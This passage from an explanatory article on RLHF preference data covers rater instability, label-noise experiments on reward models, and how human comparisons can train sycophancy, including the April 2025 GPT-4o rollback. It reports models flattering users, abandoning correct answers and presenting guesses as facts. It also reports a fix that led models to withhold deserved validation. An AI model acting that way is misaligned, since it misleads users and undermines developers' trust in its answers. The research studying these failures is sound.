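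The result casts more doubt on raters' written reasons. In a fifth of the swaps, people defended a choice they hadn't made, and their reasons for unnoticed swaps were about as long, and took about as long to write, as their reasons for choices they had made. HelpSteer3 and GopherCite both asked raters to justify their choices, but these justifications may describe what raters saw while writing rather than what decided the choice.

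A swap could also affect later choices. In earlier experiments with faces and political attitudes, people who accepted a swapped choice later shifted towards it. Wu didn't test whether this happened with responses.

AI judges may have the same problem. Wu told fifteen language models, all of them well behind today's best, that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the models had first given only a choice, without reasoning, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

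### The same choice three days later

Asking someone to repeat a comparison is a more direct test of stability. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this in a study of whether people like assistants to use stored information about them. Participants compared two responses to each question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

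Participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had first called one response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had first called it "slightly better". They could also answer "about the same", so some mismatches may be changes from a preference to a tie rather than reversals. Someone answering at random, but choosing a tie as often as participants in the full study did, would have matched about 41% of the time.

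With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 77%, and the actual range is wider because only ten people made the comparisons. The gap between strong and slight preferences is expected, but in a sample this small it could easily be due to chance.

Even so, 68% is low enough that unstable choices alone could, in principle, produce the disagreement that researchers often attribute to differences between people. Ignoring ties, people who made their usual choice 80% of the time would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, and two such people with identical tastes would agree with each other equally often. Sparrow's raters agreed at a similar rate, 67%, although they chose among three responses.

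Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler's 2018 study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that raters' own inconsistency doesn't account for all of the disagreement between them. In it, 14 university students compared 400 pairs of machine translations, 100 of which were repeated later in the task. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.51 for the students' agreement with their own earlier choices and was 0.24 for their agreement with one another. The students were inconsistent, but some of their differences from one another lasted at least until the repeat.

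A second group of 16 students scored single translations from one to five, and their self-agreement was 0.40. This fits the common belief that people compare more consistently than they score, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

Scores can be very unstable when the rater has little reason to care. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* identified 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange. In 136 of these pairs, the ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant rated an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper treats this participant as having no real preference in this case.

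Some of these gaps may have another explanation. PRISM's participants rated up to four responses side by side, and a plain greeting may deserve a higher mark next to three bad replies than next to three good ones. Comparing the same two responses would avoid this problem, which is one reason to give the three-day study more weight despite its size.

### How raters read the responses

Some instability may come from how people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded 300 people as they judged 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, with three people for each pair. The text was blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it. Mouse tracking replaced eye tracking, which needs special equipment and a laboratory visit.

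Readers reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing. They often skipped the later part of a response, especially the one they rejected. This is a sensible way to save effort when one response is plainly worse, and people who read less did not disagree more. But it makes errors near the end easier to miss. In the sourdough example, the false advice to throw out the starter came at the end of four paragraphs, so a rater who stopped halfway would have missed it and seen mainly the sympathy.

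People who agreed with each other were more likely to go back and check a response, while those who disagreed were more likely to move back and forth between the two responses. De Langis and colleagues interpret the back-and-forth as indecision, which seems right, but the pairs could also have been harder. Overall agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.25. The new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time, compared with 56% for Wu's participants, who saw a different selection of pairs.

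### Reversing labels before training

To test how much a reward model is harmed by choices that might come out differently on another day, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. The test pairs kept their original labels. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one on Gemma 2 (2 billion).

The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses in the test pairs. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that reversing 16% of the labels would halve the margin for DeBERTa, and that reversing 33% would halve it for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, changed little at first. For DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points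 with 30%. With 50% reversed, the labels contained no information, and accuracy fell to chance.

The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. Suppose raters prefer response A with probability $q$, and a random share $p$ of the labels is then reversed. The share of labels favouring A becomes

$$q' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2p)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 90% of raters prefer response A and 30% of labels are reversed, 66% of the labels still favour A. The best-fitting gap between the scores falls from 2.2 to 0.66, but A still scores higher. As long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, a model with enough data should still rank the responses correctly, only with less confidence.

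Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, had found the same pattern in four datasets. As they reversed more labels, their models' predictions moved towards 50%. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, with the worst result on Anthropic's data. The researchers therefore slightly overstate the models' robustness when they describe accuracy as unaffected until 30–40% of labels were wrong.

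Because real models have limited data, reversing labels changed the order of some scores as well as shrinking the gaps between them. If every gap had only shrunk by the same proportion, the effect would be easy to correct, since reranking uses only the order of the scores and a developer could lower $\beta$ to match in reinforcement learning. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa's choice changed on about 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by less than a point because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong while 5% went from wrong to right. The correlation between score and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

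Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were reversed, but each damaged model's own scores kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer looking only at those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the benefit was measured with another reward model, the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have found the responses.

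It is hard to say how close real datasets are to these levels. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong before the experiment reversed any. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for the same dataset. If Anthropic's researchers and raters made independent mistakes equally often, their 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24% for each group. All these figures assume that each pair has a right answer, which is doubtful for many pairs.

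### Why close calls may matter more

People are more likely to change their minds about a close call, so Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing the clearest choices left most of the reward signal intact in both models, but reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed it. DeBERTa's choice changed on 40% of test pairs when the closest choices were reversed, compared with 23% for the clearest.

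Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close calls. In the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair changes the model in proportion to the probability it assigns to the wrong outcome. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by four points has a weight of 0.02, while a pair with equal scores has a weight of 0.5. The model therefore soon learns little from clear pairs but continues to learn finer distinctions from close ones. Reversing all the close pairs makes it learn those distinctions backwards. Reversing the clearest pairs may do less harm because many moderately clear pairs still train the model on the same broad distinctions correctly.

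This account is plausible but incomplete. If the model scores a clear pair the original way, the reversed pair starts with a weight of 0.98, so from the formula alone one could just as well expect reversing clear choices to do more damage.

An earlier experiment on the same dataset also suggests the opposite. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models and ranked the training pairs by the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. In about a quarter of pairs the average gap was negative, meaning the models on the whole favoured the rejected response. A new model trained only on the lowest fifth of pairs did worse than chance, and reversing those labels improved its performance. A model trained on the next fifth, where the gaps were near zero, learned almost nothing.

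If a reward model learns almost nothing from close calls, reversing those choices shouldn't ruin it. The two studies may have sorted the pairs differently, and Wu doesn't explain how the experiment measured which choices were close. Wang and colleagues also tested on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned, so their improvement partly reflects agreement with GPT-4. The claim that errors on close calls do the most harm is uncertain until someone repeats both experiments with the same measure.

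### Raters under strain

Averaging enough labels reduces random instability, but it does not reduce a change that affects many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material could cause such a change. Raters under strain might start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

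In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. An even split becomes 53 to 47, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 53% more precise. The gap in reward is only 0.12, but if the starting model produced the two responses equally often, the best policy with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would produce the comforting one 77% of the times it produced one of the two.

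These numbers are invented, and the paper has no data on raters. It presents a hypothesis, predictions and a plan for a pilot study. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. Even the pilot would measure the responses of three versions of one language model, not anyone's choices, so a positive result couldn't show that tired or distressed raters were the cause. A company with its own raters could test the idea much more directly by repeating some comparisons at the start and end of a shift.

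### Repeated labels

Collecting more than one label per pair can reduce the effect of unstable judgements. If each rater independently picks the better response 80% of the time, the majority of three raters will be right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. But the same budget then covers only a third or a fifth as many pairs. A reward model averages over thousands of pairs anyway, so it can be better to collect one label on each of many pairs. Pooled results can be very stable even when single choices aren't. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, overall preferences estimated from random halves of the data matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97.

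Asking a rater to judge the same item twice measures how much of the disagreement comes from raters' own inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating a small subset of items, which would add little work.

Developers should be more careful about using the results to drop raters. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five most self-consistent of their 14 raters, agreement between raters (alpha) rose from 0.24 to 0.39. But in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent raters judged prompts to be less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Filtering raters for consistency can therefore change which views the dataset represents.

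Software can also flag labels that seem reversed. *PLC-DPO* (2026) tested one method by reversing 20% of the labels in a dataset. Given one pair with a reversed label and one with its original label, the method rated the reversed one as more suspicious 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for giving doubtful pairs less weight, but too unreliable for correcting labels.

### Strength ratings and ties

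Strength ratings are easy to collect, and the three-day study suggests they carry some information about how stable a judgement is. A developer can give slight preferences less weight, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer3. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses judgements of which of two preferences is stronger, and reports that the method still works well when most simulated errors are in close calls. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded preferences scored 84% on RewardBench with clean labels, 80% with a quarter of the labels replaced at random, and 76% with half replaced. Random replacement is milder than reversal because about half of the random labels will still favour the right response.

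Dropping slight preferences altogether is riskier. The memory study tested its reward model only on pairs in which people had called one response "much better", so its 72.8% accuracy is weak evidence of how the model would do on closer pairs. As a dialogue agent improves, more of its responses are close in quality, and a developer who discards slight preferences loses the data on those small differences.

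Letting raters declare a tie shows how much of their apparent disagreement is only hesitation. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained specialists and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs and could answer "same". The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and made opposite choices on 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. Similarly, in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements among five annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. If raters had been forced to choose, many of these ties would have become random choices recorded as preferences.

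### Recording every vote

A developer with several votes per pair can keep the split instead of the majority. If a share $q$ of raters chose A, the loss becomes

$$\text{loss} = -q\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q)\log\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The reward model then learns that a 60/40 choice was close, which a majority label hides.

Reliably estimating how raters split between two responses takes many votes. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Raters often disagreed widely, and on the pairs where they did, the scores of existing reward models matched people's ratings less well. But even with 25 votes, a 60% share has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and the same 12,500 votes could have labelled 12,500 pairs once each.

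When raters split on a pair, the split doesn't show whether they are wavering or firmly disagree, and only firm disagreement is a reason to build different models for different people. To tell which it is, several raters could judge a small sample of pairs, then judge them again a few days later with a tie option. This would add a modest cost, and the rest of the dataset could keep one label per pair.

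## Agreement with the user: sycophancy in preference data and in GPT-4o

Raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user, and extra labels can't average out this preference. A model trained on their choices can become sycophantic, meaning it affirms what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, linked this behaviour to the comparisons. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped a correct answer when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five partly on human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in that kind of feedback.

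### What the chosen responses had in common

The team took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. They scored each comparison +1 if response A had more of the quality, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. If the baker with the smelly sourdough starter had added "I'm sure it's ruined" and only response A had falsely agreed, the pair would have scored +1 for agreement and −1 for truthfulness.

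A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the label for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the size of its effect. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap between two scores split into 23 parts. The regression was Bayesian, with a prior that every effect is close to zero, so a feature needed strong evidence to get a large estimated effect. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the full text of the same data, predicted about 72%, so the labels captured most of the information a reward model could use.

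Each feature had a small effect. Even the strongest raised a response's chance of being chosen only from 50% to about 56%, other things being equal. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, so the effects of agreement and truthfulness oppose each other when the user is wrong.

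The agreement label has a weakness, though, because GPT-4 judged in a single question which response better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". Giving a vegetarian a meatless recipe therefore counts as agreement, and so does telling someone that their fear of vaccines is justified.

### Separating warranted agreement from sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement with the user. The team used a language model to identify the user's claims, judge whether each was valid, and rate each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They counted agreement as inappropriate if the response failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The model's judgments matched people's on about 92% of test items.

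The table shows the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, the share in which it was less agreeable, and the share in which only one of the two responses agreed inappropriately.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Only the chosen one agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
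| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Raters tended to choose the more agreeable response, but often because the user was right. In HH-RLHF and Arena, chosen responses were less likely than rejected ones to dispute a valid claim. When exactly one response agreed inappropriately, raters chose that response about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

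These averages combine very different results. When Arena visitors made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, they chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. For the same kind of claim in Community Alignment, people chose the less agreeable response more often, by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. That seems fair for Community Alignment. For the other two datasets, whether the conclusion holds depends on how much training magnifies a bias of 55% or 58%, and the Meta team didn't train any models on the human comparisons.

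### Convincing wrong answers against correct ones

Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether a reward model scores agreement above truth. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that a probability density can never exceed one, and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them and asks for a comment. A model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest.

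They then scored these responses with the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favoured the sycophantic response, which was the most persuasive of thousands, while the correction offered no details. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

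The "hardest" misconceptions are those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. A reward model from the same company may well have shared these errors, so some of the 45% could reflect factual errors rather than a bias toward agreement. Human raters, who couldn't look anything up and weren't the user in the dialogue, also usually preferred the correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

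### Mixed results from optimisation

Optimising against a reward model that sometimes favours agreement did not always increase sycophancy. Reranking up to 32 samples with Claude 2's reward model selected responses that were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

The team gave the same reward model a modified dialogue, which opened with the user asking for the truth and telling the assistant to ignore any mistakes the user made. The responses it then picked were consistently less sycophantic. Only the opening of the dialogue had changed, so the reward model could already identify the more truthful response but didn't always give it the higher score.

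During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to users' opinions and repeated their mistakes about poems. But it was already sycophantic before this stage, so its earlier training must also have contributed.

### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when optimisation increases or reduces a behaviour. They start from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective, which multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. The optimisation strength, $s = 1/\beta$, grows as the KL penalty weakens.

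Let $g$ be 1 for responses that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest. The average of $g$ after training is the old average reweighted by $e^{sr}$, or $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{sr}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{sr}]$, where both averages are over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the old average, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, gives

$$\text{change in } g = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{sr})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{sr}]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines the direction of change. The behaviour becomes more common if it is over-represented among high-scoring responses, and rarer if under-represented.

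For sycophancy, the responses to a user with a false belief fall into two groups. A share $p$ agree with the user, and the rest correct the user. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{sr}$ among agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average among corrections. Training multiplies the total probability of each group by its average, so after rescaling the share that agrees is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

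Suppose 40% of the starting model's responses agree with the false belief, and each scores one point more than any correction. Then $m_1 = e^{s} m_0$, and $m_0$ cancels. With an optimisation strength of 1, the new share is $0.4e/(0.4e + 0.6)$, or about 64%. The table gives the new share for other starting shares and strengths, with the same one-point advantage.

| Share agreeing before training | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
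|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% | 94% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 83% | 99% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. The top row shows that this low starting rate protects the model under weak optimisation, but the protection can fail under strong optimisation.

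Only the average scores of the two groups matter when optimisation is weak, but a few exceptional responses can reverse the outcome when it is strong, because $e^{sr}$ grows quickly. For example, if every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5, agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. At a strength of 0.1, the share of responses that agree rises from 40% to 41%. At a strength of 1, the corrections that score 5 become so much more likely that this share drops to about 10%.

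Reranking follows a similar rule but depends only on the order of the scores. If every agreeing response outscores every correction, the user sees a correction only when all the samples are corrections. With eight samples, as in Sparrow, and 40% of responses agreeing with the user, that happens less than 2% of the time.

The theorem helps explain the mixed results for Claude 2. The same reward model can score agreement higher on some prompts and corrections higher on others, and the outcome also depends on which responses the starting model tends to write.

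### When raters' bias is enough

The extra point for agreement has to come from the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction can create it directly, since comparing two agreeing responses reveals nothing about agreement itself. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing response wins})}{P(\text{correction wins})}\right] > 0$$

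where the average runs over all such mixed pairs. If the model fits the raters imperfectly, the bias also has to be larger than a margin that depends on how badly it fits.

Winning most comparisons does not guarantee that weak optimisation will increase agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons with corrections, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09 because the near-certain losses weigh heavily in the average. Weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement.

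This condition makes it possible to estimate how the biases in the Meta data could affect training. If inappropriately agreeing responses had a 58% chance of winning every mixed comparison, matching their average in HH-RLHF, their scores would be about 0.32 points higher. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, or a strength of 10, an initial 40% share of such responses would grow to about 94%. The increase in real training should be much smaller, because a reward model is unlikely to learn the same bonus for every prompt, and some agreeing responses probably won for other reasons, such as length. Still, a small average bias in the choices doesn't guarantee a small effect on the trained model.

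Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the belief themselves. If shared belief matters a lot, the bias should be stronger when raters judge replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is. The three datasets in the Meta study offer limited support at best. Raters started the conversations in all three, yet Community Alignment shows almost no bias. In a proper test, the people who wrote the messages and a separate group of raters would judge the same responses.

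### Reward models that favour agreement

To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from the earlier tests by Sharma's team. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that the answer is yes. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored all the responses with three public reward models of up to 7 billion parameters.

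Agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure is rough because the two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles, and the team didn't control for length or tone. A few prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks the assistant for its favourite colour and guesses blue.

The team then reranked another model's responses. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on the others. This was mostly to be expected, since the same reward model measured the gap in average scores and picked the responses, but gaps measured on one model's responses might not have carried over to another's. Separately, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

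The paper's proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

In the example with the one-point advantage, $\lambda$ is 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves the share at 40%. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced among all policies that don't increase agreement, so it should preserve most of the other benefits of training. It keeps sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce it below the original 40%.

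The developer also needs software to detect, during training, whether a user's belief is false and whether a response endorses it. Agreement can be subtle, as when a response mentions only the evidence on the user's side, and a policy might learn to agree in ways the software misses. The team didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under reranking.

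### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's training already used many other signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

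A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two. In a comparison, both responses answer the same message, so the user's mood and the difficulty of the question affect them equally. A single rating doesn't control for these. People may press thumbs-up more often when the topic is pleasant or the news is good, and most may press nothing. But a thumbs-down records that a response was bad, which a forced choice between two responses can't do. OpenAI hasn't described how it turned these ratings into a reward.

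OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable responses. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

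An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering response, and three changes each add 0.2. With only one change, flattery still lowers the score by 0.3 points, and at an optimisation strength of 10 the share of flattering responses falls from 10% to about 0.5%. With all three, flattery raises the score by 0.1 points and the share rises to 23%. OpenAI's account doesn't include results from removing its actual changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

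### What the tests had shown

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. In a trial with a small number of users, the company tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Although the Model Spec discourages sycophancy, no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

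The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured immediate approval, which the new reward signal also encouraged. A model that had learned to please people too much would have done well on both. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker had compared what appeared to be the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery, so the differences might only reflect that fix.

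Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In other words, the official criteria had been right, but the training had rewarded something else.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small changes, and let volunteers try some updates early. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that OpenAI had also promised, in its first statement, a choice of default personalities and ways for users to give feedback during a conversation.

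### Other ways to reduce sycophancy

Besides changing the reward, developers can change how they collect and weight comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, and giving less weight to groups in which raters rewarded unwarranted agreement. They also suggest recruiting a more representative set of raters. Community Alignment drew raters from five countries and showed near-zero bias, which is encouraging, but its responses and topics also differed from those in the other datasets.

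Replacing raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. The Meta team asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with 20 such sets of criteria, and again with criteria that favoured the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The researchers had chosen values likely to show an effect, and 20 random values produced differences in both directions.

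Information about the user can also increase sycophancy after training. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. An assistant could therefore leave out the user's profile when a question is purely factual.

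The simplest remedy is to tell the model to put accuracy first. *FIGS* (2026) tested such an instruction on eight recent models, and all became clearly less sycophantic over several turns of conversation. But they also failed more often to validate users who deserved it, which a developer who measures only sycophancy would miss. This failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

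### Has sycophancy fallen?

Recent models do almost perfectly on the older tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports sycophancy rates at or near zero for four models on questions like those from 2023. On the Meta team's single-message test, which gives no credit for agreeing with a bad claim, GPT-4o agreed inappropriately about 28% of the time. The later GPT-5.2 did so about 5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 0.2%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 24% of the time. The models were more than twice as likely to agree inappropriately with users who sounded hostile to disagreement as with users who welcomed it.

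Models do worse in longer conversations. Without the instruction about accuracy, the models in *FIGS* failed between 26% and 64% of the sycophancy scenarios, and five of the eight failed about half or more. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had average sycophancy rates of roughly 40–50% on questions about images. Claude's rate was above 70% for pathology images but only 0.9% for questions about social stereotypes, perhaps because developers train models more to avoid stereotypes.

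Newer models aren't always less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy rose from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 and returned to about its earlier level in 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the points that models released up to September 2026 offered for and against a decision the user was leaning towards. Every model gave more points in favour, with no significant trend since 2024. Some users were presumably leaning the right way, so this measure includes warranted agreement and could stay flat even if models had become better at objecting to bad decisions.

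## Convincing errors: whether raters reward truth

A false response can win a comparison because it agrees with the user. It can also win when the user has no opinion, because the rater doesn't notice the error.

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant whether a tent is waterproof, and the product listing doesn't include that information. In response A, the assistant answers yes and praises the sealed seams. In response B, it tells the shopper that the information isn't in the listing and suggests asking the seller. Response A sounds plausible and may be true, but it isn't honest, because the assistant has presented a guess as a fact.

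A rater who sees only these two responses can judge how plausible each is, but needs more information, such as the manufacturer's specifications, to judge whether A is true. As with Sparrow, the rater can't tell from the responses alone whether the model is honest.

A simple model shows how much depends on catching errors. Say one response is true and the other false. The rater finds the error with probability $d$ and then picks the true response. If the rater misses it, style decides, and the true response wins with probability $s$:

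$$P(\text{true response wins}) = d + (1-d)\,s$$

If the false response sounds more confident, $s$ might be 0.4. The rater then prefers the true response in most comparisons only if they find the error more than one time in six.

### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how often raters miss errors and whether a response's style affects how many they miss. Five models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some responses, the researchers gave the model no style instruction. For the others, they added a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words, or to use complex technical language.

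One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the responses, a second scored their overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers then carefully checked 300 responses themselves. The table excludes refusals, and its last column is the ratio of the crowdworkers' figure to the researchers'.

| Style instruction | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to researchers | Ratio |
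|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |

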